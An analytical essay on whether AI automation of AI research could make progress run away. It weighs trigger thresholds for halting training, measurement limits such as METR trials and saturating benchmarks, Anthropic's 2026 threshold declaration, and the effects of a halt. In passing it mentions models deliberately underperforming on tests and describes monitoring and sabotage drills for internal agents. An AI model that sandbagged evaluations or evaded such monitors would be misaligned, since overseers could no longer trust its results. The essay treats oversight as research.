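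An average over two years can also hide a recent rise. A 15% return on each of the 16 points would have made research about ten times as productive. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that they had become about twelve times as productive. They were presumably using a model well above Opus 4.8, so the gain was spread over more than 16 points. Even so, the twelvefold figure would bring the return much closer to the threshold than the fourfold figure did.

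Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress took more research spending than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that *b* is above zero, which nearly everyone accepts, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1, because AI labour could grow faster than the difficulty does. The Forethought researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a related estimate in 2025. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, past software gains alone don't speed up later gains enough for progress to accelerate, so self-sustaining acceleration would require further feedback, such as AI doing the research.

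### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is already strengthening research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records in three fields from before and after January 2026.

In cybersecurity, reports of software vulnerabilities have risen sharply. People reported nine vulnerabilities in the data-transfer tool cURL in 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from six in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Microsoft's reports were running at about two and a half times the previous year's rate. Many of the extra flaws in cURL and OpenSSL carry a note that AI helped to find them, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's do, so AI's part in the increase there is uncertain. The new discoveries may also matter less on average, since reports of severe flaws have generally accelerated less than reports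 of minor ones, and the number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly.

METR thinks progress in mathematics is probably accelerating, but the acceleration is hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics preprints in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, but a preprint isn't necessarily a discovery. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance. AI helped solve three problems from such lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but that is too few to establish a trend.

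METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field most relevant to a runaway loop. It tracked seven long-running series, including contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as quickly as possible, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the speed of a commercial optimisation program. AI set a new record in the image-classifier contest, cutting a 2.59-second training run by about 23%, and made five contributions to the language-model contest. None of the seven series curves upwards as the vulnerability counts do.

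METR finds this puzzling, because researchers reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. People may have spent far more on looking for security flaws, or AI may be better suited to finding them. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models, so public contests can't fully show what its internal models can do. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

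The public record is therefore decent evidence that algorithmic progress has not sped up dramatically outside the companies, but weak evidence about what happens inside them. METR used private data when it later measured the near-doubling of pace at Anthropic.

A new kind of model can also make benchmark scores rise faster for a while, without any feedback loop from automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

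*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the arrival of general superintelligence soon after automated research as "almost the default story of AI progress". Cunningham and colleagues think a narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in tasks with answers that a computer can check, including many kinds of algorithm design. This would speed up medicine less, but it could still be dangerous because hacking is one of the checkable tasks.

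### How much stronger the loop would have to be

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller shortfall, a factor of only about 1.7 (15% versus 9%).

The gap mostly disappears if AI has helped research less than Anthropic's engineers thought. If the true return were 1.5% to 3% per point instead of 15%, the 16 points since early 2025 would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is plausible, because technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, and self-reports tend to be too high. But in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output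 of individual researchers there. Doubled research productivity would leave a shortfall of about 3.5 times.

Naam has some evidence for the lower figures. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more ECI points double the length of task that a model can complete. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about four hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks in July, it had that success rate on tasks that take a person around 15 minutes. Naam says the two sets of tasks differ, but a sixteenfold difference would help explain why a large gain in benchmark scores might produce a small gain in research.

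A fivefold shortfall may be less safe than it sounds, because the strength of the loop isn't fixed. If the return per point doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would last a little over two years and a 1.7-fold one about nine months. That growth rate is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute would triple in speed before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. Many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic, and thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But full automation is a forecast about *E*, and whether progress would then run away still depends on *r* and on the chips.

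### Where a trigger should sit

Published estimates of *r* range from well below 1 to about 2, which doesn't establish that automated research would run away. The estimates are therefore a poor basis for a halt that assumes it will, and equally for waiting until full automation. Runaway progress remains possible, and even a speed-up that fades can bring several years of progress in less than two years.

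If *r* is above 1, an early threshold leaves a surprising amount of time. When *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, progress reaches twice its initial speed after about 23 months, when software is 32 times better. It reaches five times its initial speed after about 37 months, when software is about 3,000 times better. The model breaks down at 46 months. A twofold trigger like Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's would leave about 23 months before that point. A fivefold trigger like OpenAI's would leave about nine, and OpenAI's test would take several of those months to confirm.

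A speed test works less well if automation arrives suddenly. In the burst with *r* at 0.7, progress is five times faster from the first day, so twofold and fivefold tests would both trigger at once, too late to give any warning. Only a test of partial automation, done before a company starts using a new model, could catch such a jump in time, which strengthens the case for pairing that test with a twofold speed test.

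The length of a halt also depends on *r*. If progress would slow by itself, developers might need to slow down only for the year or two when progress is too fast for their checks. If it would keep accelerating, resuming under the same conditions would restart the feedback loop, so a temporary halt would help only if people used the time to improve oversight.

The return per capability point could serve as a warning. Before adopting a new model, a company could measure how much the model speeds up a sample of real research projects and divide that speedup by the improvement in capability. If the return climbed from 9% towards 15%, the company would have reason to prepare to stop, even if overall progress had not yet sped up. The threshold could be anywhere from 7% to 42% on the published estimates, so a cautious trigger would have to use the low end, which Anthropic may already have passed.

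## Can the threshold be measured before it is crossed?

A company can prepare for a halt only if it can tell from some measurement that progress is about to speed up. Many current measurements stop working as models improve, and others show a speed-up only months after it begins.

### Tests that the models outgrow

The simplest way to find out whether AI can do research is to give it research tasks and score the results. But once the best models score near the top of a test, their scores no longer show which model is better. In one test, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and asked to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, finds that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant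 to stay difficult for years.

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The metric has no maximum score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

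The scale may be open-ended, but METR has a limited supply of hard tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few remained that could show its limits, and the confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. For the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

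An interval that wide makes the horizon a poor early warning. Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a full working month (about 167 hours) in five months if the true horizon is now 66 hours, but in 19 months if it is 5 hours. A developer whose trigger is month-long tasks would not know whether to start preparing now or next year.

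The tasks are also self-contained and have checkable answers, whereas a researcher's goal may change halfway through a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Even in ordinary programming, a passing score can overstate a model's ability. METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test.

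Scores can also be too low. Models can often recognize tests, and METR warns that capable ones may deliberately perform below their ability. A developer also has less reason to bring out a model's full ability during a test if a high score would halt training.

Despite these faults, a clear failure on simple research tasks used to be decent evidence that full automation was not close. A full score is much less informative. As Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, test results can show that automated research is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

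### Research without an answer key

Most existing tests cover software engineering but not the choice of research ideas. Chan and colleagues note that some also draw on public sources, so the answers may be in the models' training data. A real research question with no published answer would make a harder test. A developer could give its agents a question that human researchers had just finished studying, and ask those researchers to judge the agents' paper before publishing their own.

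Each trial would need unpublished work and several hours of an expert's attention, so a developer couldn't run hundreds of them. Researchers might also mark down answers that differed from their own. But the agents couldn't have memorised the answers, and the trials would test research judgement, which may well be the last part of the job that AI takes over. If experts began to accept the agents' papers, that would be a better warning than another perfect score on a coding test.

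### Developers who won't work without AI

These tests measure what AI can do by itself. Measuring how much it speeds up people requires an estimate of how fast they would work without it, and a randomised trial is the cleanest way to get one.

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports of productivity.

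METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR still thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI had dropped out.

More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of them. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

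The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work and submits 70 hours of it to a trial, where AI saves 10% of the time. AI would finish the other 30 hours of work in a tenth of the time. The trial would show a speedup of 1.11 times, while the speedup across all 100 hours would be 1.52 times.

Some developers also ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken. Measuring what people could do without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful. METR now calls the method unreliable and is considering alternatives, including shorter trials with better pay and trials that assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to the group without AI. Assigning developers would stop them from holding back their best tasks, but it would make volunteers even harder to find.

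Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without it. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models posed little risk, METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. Counting output also requires assumptions. Kwa (2026) infers a doubling of each researcher's output from eight times as much merged code at Anthropic by assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his model.

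Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not show how much faster overall progress is. When Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and its own guess is that people working about five times faster would be enough. It also reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff estimated in October would put the company past a trigger set at doubled progress by either of the lower estimates, but well short of it by Anthropic's own.

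### How much of the research AI leads

Developers have also begun to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

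Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. These records miss the thinking people do away from their screens, so the index may overstate AI's share. The measured share also depends on how Anthropic divides the work into tasks. A long list of small coding jobs would make it look larger than a short list of major decisions would.

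OpenAI's claim to have built an automated "research intern" is, like Anthropic's claim, the company's own assessment. The two can't be compared because Anthropic's describes a share of the work and OpenAI's describes what a system can do.

The share of research work done by AI also has no fixed relationship to the speed of research. Suppose AI does its share 50 times faster than people would. By Amdahl's law, raising that share from 26% to 36% makes research only 1.15 times faster, while raising it from 90% to 100% makes research almost six times faster. Chan and colleagues warn about this last step, because research could be almost wholly automated and still be held up by the need for people to set its direction. Automating that one activity might barely move the index but could accelerate progress dramatically.

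### Why a doubled pace takes months to confirm

Speed tests measure only how fast models improve, so they don't require deciding who did the work. But a single score is noisy. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, according to Epoch AI. The confidence interval for one model on that index, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. If the pace doubled, the extra gain after one month would be 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from noise, and it would take about five and a half months to exceed the width of that interval. Scores from several models or more precise internal tests would shorten the wait, but a company will want to be sure before it stops its main business.

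Suppose, then, that a developer waits six months for confirmation, and that a dangerous capability is three years away at the old pace.

| | Pace unchanged | Pace doubles and stays there | Pace doubles, then doubles again every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress during the six months, at the old pace | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Pace when confirmation comes | 1× | 2× | 4× |
| Time left before the dangerous capability | 30 months | 12 months | Under 4 months |

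In the last column, the pace has already quadrupled by the time the developer confirms that it has doubled. An outside study as long as METR's 78 days at Anthropic would then take up most of the remaining time. A steeper rise would be easier to detect, because the extra gain would exceed seven points in less than four months, but the pace would have tripled by then.

Outsiders would find out even later, because the best models are internal. thezvi notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The continuing acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. Seeing confidential evidence doesn't remove the doubt either, since METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

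It is also hard to know how fast the models would have improved without AI's help. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. A trigger based only on a doubling in the speed of progress would have come close to firing that year, even though AI was doing little of the research.

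Anthropic's current speed test guards against this mistake by requiring that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. But applying the test requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, and METR's trials show that such estimates have become difficult even for single programming tasks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has access to all the company's data, wrote in November that AI was speeding up its research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", ETV Bharat reports.

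### Signs that could come earlier

A leading indicator changes before the threshold is crossed, and a lagging one only afterwards. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for automated AI research. They describe the first two as leading indicators and warn that many of the others lag. The last column of the table below extends this classification to all 14.

| Metric | What a company would record | When it would change |
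|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as coding, replicating papers and choosing ideas | Before |
| Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and the two together | Before |
| Sabotage drills | Share of deliberate sabotage by a test model that the company's checks catch | Before |
| Misalignment tests | How readily a model deceives, sabotages or games its score | Before |
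| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | After |
| Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and gains from it | During |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | During |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing its work | During |
| Later defects | Share of AI's work that turns out to be faulty | After |
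| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | After |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | After |
| Compute by use | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Possibly before |
| Capital share | Computing power as a share of research spending | After |
| Permissions | What AI may do, and what needs human approval | Possibly before |

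A list of what AI agents are permitted to do takes little effort to compile and could change early. Before agents routinely start large training runs, someone has to decide to allow it, and a regulator could ask for notice of that decision instead of waiting for its effects. But the formal list may not match what happens in practice if people approve every request without reading it.

How a company divides its computing power might also give some warning, because running many research agents takes chips, and companies plan large workloads months ahead. A growing company would use more chips for everything, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power used by internal agents with the amount that serves customers. If the internal share rose quickly, the company would be investing in automated research before any benchmark showed a result. That investment might fail, so this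 sign would produce some false alarms.

Sabotage drills would help to show whether oversight was keeping up. Anthropic already publishes some figures on its monitoring, summarised by Mint. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures cover only what the monitors caught. If Anthropic planted 100 known acts of sabotage and the monitors stopped 60, it would have some idea of how much they miss. It could run that drill before giving a new model any real research.

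In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes an indicator that isn't on the list. Developers would share their models' log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (a geometric mean) has risen from 37% to more than 45%.

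This measure doesn't saturate as task tests do, and a developer knows its value before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable research agent. A sudden improvement could therefore prompt extra tests early in development.

thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining, and that companies are hard to compare because they use different data and their models divide up text differently. OpenAI's figure barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models learned to reason at length and became far more capable. A trigger based on perplexity would have missed all of those gains. Pachocki himself says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

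An early trigger would therefore have to combine several imperfect signs, and it would sometimes give false alarms. It would also depend on honest reporting, because a company that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a single company about to cross the threshold. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor its metrics from inside the company. If they could also see the list of what its agents are permitted to do, they would know when agents gained the right to start training runs, before any agent had started one.

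## How Anthropic came to declare its own threshold met

Anthropic faced most of these measurement problems in 2026. In February it argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and in November it declared that it had met its own threshold. METR reviewed the company's evidence three times that year, which probably makes this the best-documented case of a developer deciding whether it had met such a threshold.

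### February: a sound conclusion on weak evidence

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters because there were so few respondents.

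METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It was persuaded by evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for judging a model already in use, but a halt trigger can't depend on evidence that only appears after release. Other readers had even less information than METR because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

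### August: just under two

Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14 and covered events up to July 15. By then the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and its best task-based tests had saturated. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

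Anthropic showed METR a private version of the report, in which it sounded less sure. Its central estimate there was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. At that pace, a year of work brings about 11 days less progress than a doubling would. No existing measure of AI progress is nearly that precise, so METR was right to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

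On November 5, METR first published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. People could accept the figure of 1.97 and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because automation also has to account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

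### Eleven weeks inside the company

For its third review, METR conducted its own investigation. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

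The investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. According to METR's account, quoted by TheZvi, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive to share.

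METR's main published measurement, the 1.9-fold pace since October 2025, uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold pace in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

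Other ways of reading the scores give quite different results.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord, treating Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

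METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes every developer. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Ord, a philosopher, objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change of pace. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check that evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt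 on it, and says he came away convinced.

### How much of it was AI?

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

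Much of the reasoning behind that number is secret. Part of the published evidence is that the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also said they found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". They saw "signs of life" that AI might soon independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

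The staff polls point the same way, but METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. On Slack, staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The rise between the two polls may be more informative than either figure, because if staff overestimated by the same factor both times, their productivity did about double between the two models. But nobody knows whether the error stayed the same.

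The 80% estimate matters because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's criteria include a comparison with how fast progress would be without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 to be double the pace without AI.

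A company can therefore double its old pace without meeting the policy's test. But the figure of 2.7 is within METR's range, and the calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, the pace without AI would be lower and the threshold closer. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a defensible reading, though the public numbers aren't enough to settle the question.

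METR also lists reasons its estimate of the pace could be wrong in either direction. AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects had grown. Members of the team disagreed with each other, and the team's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they got more detailed information.

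### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, and it included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

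In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. Anthropic's worry about helping other developers go faster is plausible. It creates a lasting problem for any trigger of this kind, because the best evidence that research has sped up will often be a description of how to speed it up. A developer could still give that description to a government or an auditor bound to secrecy. TheZvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

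### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to tell investors about its risks. Zinner quotes three versions of the prospectus in an article that credits a bot as co-author. Rodriguez separately describes the last version the same way.

In the first version, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. On November 2 it admitted that it had previously recognised such an acceleration only afterwards, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

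The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold includes two tests. Mythos 5.2 did not meet the replacement test, since it did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and engineers. But the speed test covers progress across models, and an expected doubling is enough to meet it.

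Suppose that progress is now 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the company forecasts 2.3 times for next year. No current model has doubled the pace of progress, but the company expects a future one to, so it has met its threshold. These figures are invented, because Anthropic did not disclose its own. It also did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

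The prospectus was an odd place to announce the decision, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, but it has little to lose by including one that never materialises. That probably made Anthropic more willing to say it had met the threshold. The determination could still be correct, but investors' lawyers may have influenced its timing as much as the research did.

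### What the declaration changed

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company had replaced its earlier trigger in February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The policy instead sets out work for Anthropic to do. Besides keeping the records of AI development described earlier, the company plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are misaligned, including by examining their internal workings. It also aims to find ways around its own safeguards better than all the participants combined in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Outside reviewers are to examine the resulting risk reports. thezvi had described the February version of the policy as "a plan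 of action, not a set of commitments", and Anthropic's November response fits that description. The company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

On November 5, McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the pace of progress at Anthropic, its position under the policy and its new safety measures. Anthropic does not seem to have published it by early December. At the end of November, Amodei announced the delay to the next model's pretraining and the 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. These restraints are real, but Anthropic chose them and could have declared the threshold met without them. Its competitors had no reason to respond to the declaration. Google released the fourth of its Gemini 4 frontier models on November 18.

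### If a halt had depended on it

A trigger that relied on Anthropic's declaration might have taken effect late. METR thinks the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, 118 days before the filing of November 10. At twice the old pace, 118 days would bring as much progress as nearly eight months did before. Model 3 and Model 4 both finished training in that period, which a halt in mid-July would have prevented.

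If most of the researchers were right that Anthropic had not crossed by July, the delay was shorter, and the declaration may have come before the doubling. Counting expected progress was meant to allow such an early declaration, but how early the trigger goes off depends on how good the forecasts are. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A trigger based on his forecast would not have gone off.

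Amodei and McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final judgement. METR knew more than any other outsider but could only publish an opinion, which it did almost four months after the date in question. An outside body with the power to decide would have needed the same data in July and a rule for borderline results such as 1.97. One such rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the developer can show that the pace is probably below it. In August, that rule would have put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which privately thought it might already be above two.

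Anthropic could also give METR its predicted scores and dates for the next few models, and let METR publish later how accurate they were. This would show whether the company's next determination deserved trust, though it would not justify the November one today.

An automatic stop might also have made the declaration less likely. In November, Anthropic could say that it had met its threshold and continue training. If the declaration had shut down its main business in the month it planned to sell shares, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep saying "less than 2", and the evidence was uncertain enough to allow that. A threshold with real consequences therefore needs someone other than the developer to decide when it has been crossed.

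## Would halting frontier training stop AI-driven algorithmic progress?

If an outside body had ordered every frontier developer to halt training in July 2026, the next models would not have appeared, but the models already speeding up research would have kept working. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Models able to automate AI research could therefore drive rapid algorithmic progress without any large training run.

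Developers would also keep most of their research capacity. If final training runs use about 10% of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a halt would not affect the other 90%. Moving the freed chips to experiments would allow about 11% more experiments. AI agents could test thousands of ideas on small models, and developers could save the best ones until the halt ended.

A halt would still weaken the feedback loop. Without new models, the agents would stay about as capable as they were at the halt, apart from gains from better tools, better prompts and longer thinking. More efficient inference would allow more copies to run, but they would have to share the same chips for experiments. So a halt would probably keep research from accelerating much further, but it wouldn't undo the acceleration that had triggered it.

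### What a fixed budget becomes worth

At threefold algorithmic progress a year, a fixed amount of computing power is worth three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. If AI doubles the growth rate, the yearly factor becomes nine, and after two years the same budget is worth 81 times as much. In general,

value of a fixed budget after *t* years = *g*^(*m* × *t*)

where *g* is the yearly factor without AI's help and *m* is how many times faster AI makes the growth.

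| Yearly progress | Worth after two years | Worth after two years if AI doubles the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.3× | 5× |
| 2.1× | 4.4× | 19× |
| 3× | 9× | 81× |
| 10× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 60× | 3,600× | 13 million× |

Barnett reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold, though some are lower still. The bottom of the last column is hard to believe, and the highest estimates may already include some of AI's contribution, in which case doubling them counts that contribution twice.

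The estimates differ partly because some leave out improvements made after pretraining, and partly because they use different methods. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues inferred progress from hundreds of past models. Their yearly rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Parker Whitfill has argued that this gain may be about ten times too high, because the models with better methods also tended to be larger.

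### Gains that appear only at scale

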